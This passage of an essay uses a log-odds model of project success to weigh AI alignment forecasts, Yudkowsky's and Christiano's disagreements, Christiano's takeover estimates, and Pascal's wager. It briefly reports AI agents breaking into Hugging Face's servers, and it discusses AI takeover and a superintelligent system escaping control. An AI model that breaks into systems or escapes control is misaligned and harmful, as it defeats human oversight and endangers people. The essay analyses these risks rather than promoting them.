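One reader of the dialogue asked whether Coral could make a million predictions as confident as the one about Topaz and be wrong only once. In 2008, Yudkowsky had applied the same test to himself about the Large Hadron Collider, and he did not think he could pass it. If Coral is 99% sure of her one-in-a-million odds but allows a 1% chance that Topaz's real chance is 15%, Topaz's overall chance is about 0.15%, or 1,500 times her figure.

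The same reasoning applies when a forecaster thinks x could lie anywhere in a wide range. Suppose her uncertainty about x follows a normal distribution centered on her best guess of −7, with a standard deviation of 5. She then gives about a two in three chance that x lies between −12 and −2, which means odds between 160,000 to 1 and 7 to 1 against success. Averaging over the whole distribution gives the figures in the last row of the table.

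| Uncertainty about x (standard deviation) | Chance of success | After adding one unit to x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 12.9% |

With the widest uncertainty, the overall chance of success is 9.4%, about a hundred times higher than if x were certainly −7. Most of that 9.4% comes from the 8% chance that x is above zero, where the project is more likely to succeed than not. One unit of improvement adds about 3.5 percentage points instead of 0.16, because the project may be on the steep part of the curve without anybody knowing it.

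Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that surprises in a hard and unfamiliar field mostly make success less likely, just as a rocket whose builders misunderstand rocketry usually explodes sooner rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.09%. Suppose nine surprises in ten are bad and one in ten lifts the project from −7 to 0, which is a 50% chance of success. The overall chance is still about 5%, because the bad surprises can take away at most the original 0.09%. To keep the overall chance below 0.1%, good surprises of that size would have to be rarer than about 1 in 500.

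There are good reasons to be very uncertain about x for AI alignment. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) discusses a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic that sorts the possible difficulty of alignment into five categories, but nobody yet knows which is right. The essay's rough guess is that researchers have done 10% to 20% of the work. It also estimates that the Moon landings took about 3.5 million person-years, and that mathematicians have spent perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, a computer science problem that Stephen Cook posed in 1971 and that is still open. If alignment is like the Moon landings, more people and money should raise x steadily, but if it is more like P versus NP, they may have little effect until somebody has the right idea.

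Arguments that alignment is dangerous don't settle the starting point either. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* notes that pointing out risks in a plan isn't enough to show that it has more than a 50% chance of failing, but still considers the risk unacceptable. Yudkowsky's dialogues explain well why a novel system can fail in ways its builders didn't foresee, but they contain no measurement that would distinguish x = −7 from x = −1.

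How often a forecaster should expect a clear outcome depends on the same uncertainty. An outcome is clear here if the chance of success is below 10% or above 90%, which means x is below −2.2 or above 2.2. A forecaster whose best guess is x = 0, with a standard deviation of 5, should put the chance of a clear outcome at about two in three. If the standard deviation is only 1, the chance is 3%. With a best guess of −7 and a standard deviation of 5, the chance is about 86%, almost all of it for clear failure. So an S-shaped curve doesn't make clear outcomes likely unless projects also differ enormously in their odds.

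### Backups, second attempts and partial success

In the model with 20 requirements, a project gets no second chance at any of them, but engineers usually add backups. If each requirement has an 80% chance of being met and an independent backup that also works 80% of the time, both fail only 4% of the time, and the project's chance of success rises from 1% to 44%. A second independent backup for each requirement raises it to 85%. On these assumptions, a team of ordinary ability with two backups for everything would do slightly better than an excellent team with none.

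Coral doubts that backups are independent. She imagines a company that hides seven keys in seven places. An attacker who has stolen two of them has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can take the other five. She also describes an amateur who applies 20 homemade codes in sequence, which an intern at the National Security Agency breaks in an afternoon. If each of 20 requirements has a 10% chance of a weakness that defeats its safeguard and all the backups together, the chance of meeting all 20 is at most about 12%, however many backups there are.

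Coral supports backups. After scrambling the passwords, she would still stop attackers from reading the file, in case the scrambling has an undiscovered flaw. But she advises having one main defence that is simple and solid enough to work alone. That seems right when an intelligent opponent is looking for shared weaknesses. For ordinary accidents, backups that fail for different reasons are more valuable than she suggests.

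Being able to try again changes the result even more. Suppose a project starts at odds of 100 to 1 against, and its developers learn enough from each failure to make the odds five times better. Their chances on successive attempts are 1%, 5%, 20%, 56% and 86%. The chance that at least one of the five attempts succeeds is 95%, compared with 1% if the first failure is final. Coral agrees that software companies whose products can't destroy anything important are often right to fix faults as they appear.

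The curve also treats every result as a complete success or a complete failure. One reader of the dialogue, who had worked in fraud prevention, objected that banks lose some money to fraud every year and carry on. If a system has 20 parts and the failure of each one removes a twentieth of its value, then 80% reliability preserves 80% of the value on average. Raising reliability to 81% adds one percentage point of value, whether the project is otherwise good or bad, so the curve no longer has a flat lower end. Coral asks whether the drone company limits its losses in a similar way, by capping the cash each day's flights put at risk and checking paper receipts every evening, but it does not.

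Whether AI is more like the bank or the drones depends on how much damage an early failure would do. In 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and people survived to investigate and change their methods. If a superintelligent system escaped control, people might not be able to do that.

### Christiano's disagreement and his estimates

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, the first time a failure could be fatal. But he objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thinks people will be able to learn a lot from them, though he accepts that solving a scientific problem without such lessons would be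 incredibly hard.

In terms of the curve, Christiano expects many attempts that raise x before the one that counts. Yudkowsky worries that the lessons from those attempts may not carry over to that one. He said in an earlier exchange about Christiano's ideas that he would be nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the critical stage. If weak systems behave well for reasons that stop applying to strong ones, developers could pass many early tests and still learn little about how the strong systems will behave. Neither can settle this by argument, because it depends on how systems change as they become more capable.

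Whether developers will have time to learn from failures also depends on how suddenly AI systems change. Christiano expects fairly gradual progress, which would make each system a better guide to the next. In a conversation in late 2021, he and Yudkowsky compared this view with new results. Yudkowsky said one result was an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he pointed to EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games very quickly. He said that if the report was true, it contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI. Single results like these are weak evidence about whether developers will have time to learn from failures. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* mostly sides against Christiano but still considers his list of disagreements a reasonable starting point for understanding the two positions.

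Christiano has been unusually specific about his own probabilities. In 2023 he told the podcast *Bankless* that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, according to Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. He published a fuller list that year because some people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. "Powerful AI" in the table means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

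| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| A takeover happens later, by AI that other AI systems built | 7% |
| Any AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, within 10 years of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

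The 46% is the sum of 22% for a takeover, 9% for other deaths, and 15% for other outcomes such as a permanent dystopia. He expects most humans to survive in half of the takeovers. His probability that things go badly could therefore be 11% if only takeovers that kill most humans count, 22% if all takeovers count, or 46% if all of these outcomes count. The intermediate outcomes are also a reason to doubt that a single curve from failure to success can describe the future of AI.

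Christiano said his figures had half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Near the middle of the curve, it takes very little to move a probability that far. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about four, which is less than the improvement Coral thought she might achieve with a few polite tips.

He also estimated that AI systems built by humans would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody made any effort to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expects. By his figures, those efforts raise the chance of avoiding such a takeover from 50% to 85%, an increase of 1.7 units in x. At x = −7, the same increase would raise the chance from 0.09% to 0.5%. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about humanity's starting value of x. They could agree about the shape of the curve and how much safety work improves the odds, and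 still disagree about whether that work is likely to save anyone.

### Counting progress in log-odds

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity was so far down the curve that doubling its chance of survival would take it "from 0% to 0%". He said he had worked hardest when survival seemed closer to 50%, because effort mattered more there. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish attributes three claims to Yudkowsky's April 2022 post on "death with dignity", namely that humanity is very likely doomed, that the right response is to maximize the log-odds of its survival, and that the way to do this is to think of the task as dying with dignity.

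Yudkowsky measured this "dignity" in bits, with each doubling of the odds worth one bit. Improving the odds from 1:1,000,000 to 1:1 is worth about 20 bits. This lets people compare projects and recognize progress even when every probability rounds to zero. It does not change which single action is best, because the action that raises the probability most also raises the log-odds most.

Measuring progress in log-odds can mislead people who are unsure of the current odds. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the log-odds of survival are −14 and a 10% chance that they are 0. One project would add one unit only in the first case, and another would add three units only in the second. On average, the first project adds 0.9 units and the second adds 0.3. But the first raises the chance of survival by about one in a million, while the second raises it by 4.5 percentage points. People should therefore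 average the probabilities before converting the result to log-odds.

Ladish accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but objects to the third, because he finds talk of dying with dignity demotivating. The alternative in his title comes from card games, where "playing to your outs" means playing for the cards that could still win. Yudkowsky had warned about a bad version of this in a 2017 dialogue. Amber suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, because otherwise Amber can't win. Coral replies that a person might do that once in a lifetime. Someone who makes four independent assumptions like this, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing. Ladish's approach avoids this problem if people keep track of how unlikely their paths to success are.

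In 2024, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research. Its objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide, and it believed that "nothing less" would prevent disaster. This position places humanity at the lower end of the curve, where small compromises are almost worthless because survival requires a very large change. But a legislator who thinks there is some chance that humanity is on the steep part of the curve has good reason to support a modest measure, provided it does not make a larger one less likely.

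### Working for a tiny chance

If a project has a tiny chance of success but success would save billions of lives, its supporters can multiply the chance by the number of lives and conclude that the project is still worth doing. At x = −7, one unit of improvement adds 0.16 percentage points to the chance of success. If success means survival for 8 billion people, that saves an expected 12.5 million lives. Even Coral's improvement, from one in a million to five in a million, would save an expected 32,000 lives.

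Yudkowsky rejects this kind of justification in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). He says that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail in practice. His main example is a conversation about nuclear weapons, in which the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to persuade Enrico Fermi that a chain reaction might be possible. Fermi called it a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that people may die of it.

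Yudkowsky's lesson from the story is that a person who refuses to act on tiny probabilities must be careful not to invent them, although the story seems to support multiplying a small chance by a large effect. He thinks Fermi had no physical reason to say 10%, because known physics already suggested that a chain reaction would work. He suspects that Fermi would have said 1%, or one in ten thousand, to avoid having to act if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. The multiple-stage fallacy is one way of inventing tiny probabilities, and the same warning applies to a model with 20 requirements and no backups.

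In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) criticised people who dismiss an argument because it resembles Pascal's wager, without checking whether the probability is small. A large payoff alone does not make an argument Pascalian, because the wager also depends on a tiny probability.

In a note added to the 2013 essay, he also distinguishes a project's chance of success from the difference one person makes to it. Suppose 10,000 researchers together raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 40%. On average, each adds 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 33,000. Their work is still not a Pascal's wager, because the whole effort has a substantial chance of succeeding. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes the same point about safety work and voting. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but voting can still be worthwhile because a better government would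 affect millions of people.

This distinction is sound, and it creates some difficulty for Yudkowsky's later position. In 2013 he thought the reasoning would be Pascalian only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of success, and he expected that people could find something to work on with a better chance than that. By 2022 he saw almost no chance of a good outcome by any route. People who share that view can still compare routes by how much each improves the odds, but they can no longer point to a substantial overall chance of success.

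Multiplication has a further problem when probabilities are extremely small. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes Yudkowsky's thought experiment, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless someone hands over five dollars. Even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems enough to justify paying. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* repeats an objection to Pascal's original wager, which is that many religions promise eternal rewards and punishments, so the wager gives no reason to follow one over another. A very unlikely plan to save the world faces a similar objection, because it may be just as likely to do harm. When Amber considers funding a safer rival to Topaz, Coral warns that competition might make Topaz rush, and that the rival might end up with a leader just like him. If a plan has a one in a million chance of preventing a disaster and a two in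 a million chance of causing one, the plan is worse the larger the disaster would be.

The expected 12.5 million lives are therefore a good reason to act only if people can show that the work increases x. That seems reasonable to believe for many kinds of safety research, but it is much less obvious for a new company that promises to build a dangerous system more carefully than its rivals.

### Two meanings of a 40% chance

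A forecaster who gives a project a 40% chance of success may think the project is on the steep part of the curve, where one more unit of improvement would raise its chance to 64%. Another may think there is a 40% chance that the problem is easy for this team and a 60% chance that it is far too hard. If x is 5 in the easy case and −5 in the hard one, the overall chance is also 40%, but one more unit raises it only to 41%.

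The first forecaster should want more researchers, more tests and a few extra months. The second should want to find out which case is true before committing much more money, and to have a plan for stopping if the problem proves too hard. Neither forecast is more modest. Both gave success the same probability, so we could hardly tell from a single result which forecaster understood the project better.

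Yudkowsky distrusts middling probabilities for new and dangerous technology. In 2022 he wrote that if a plan in such a field seems to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is 0%, because the estimate leaves out problems nobody has thought of. This is a useful warning against first impressions, but it goes too far as a rule. A forecaster who has already allowed for unknown problems and still says 40% should not lower the estimate for them again. The calculations with an uncertain x also show that even a very pessimistic best guess can leave an overall chance of 9%.

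The argument about the curve does give a good reason to ask anyone who offers a middling probability how much it would change if the project had, for example, twice as many safety researchers or another year. Christiano came close to answering this when he put the probability of a takeover at 50% without any effort to prevent it and 15% with the efforts he expects.
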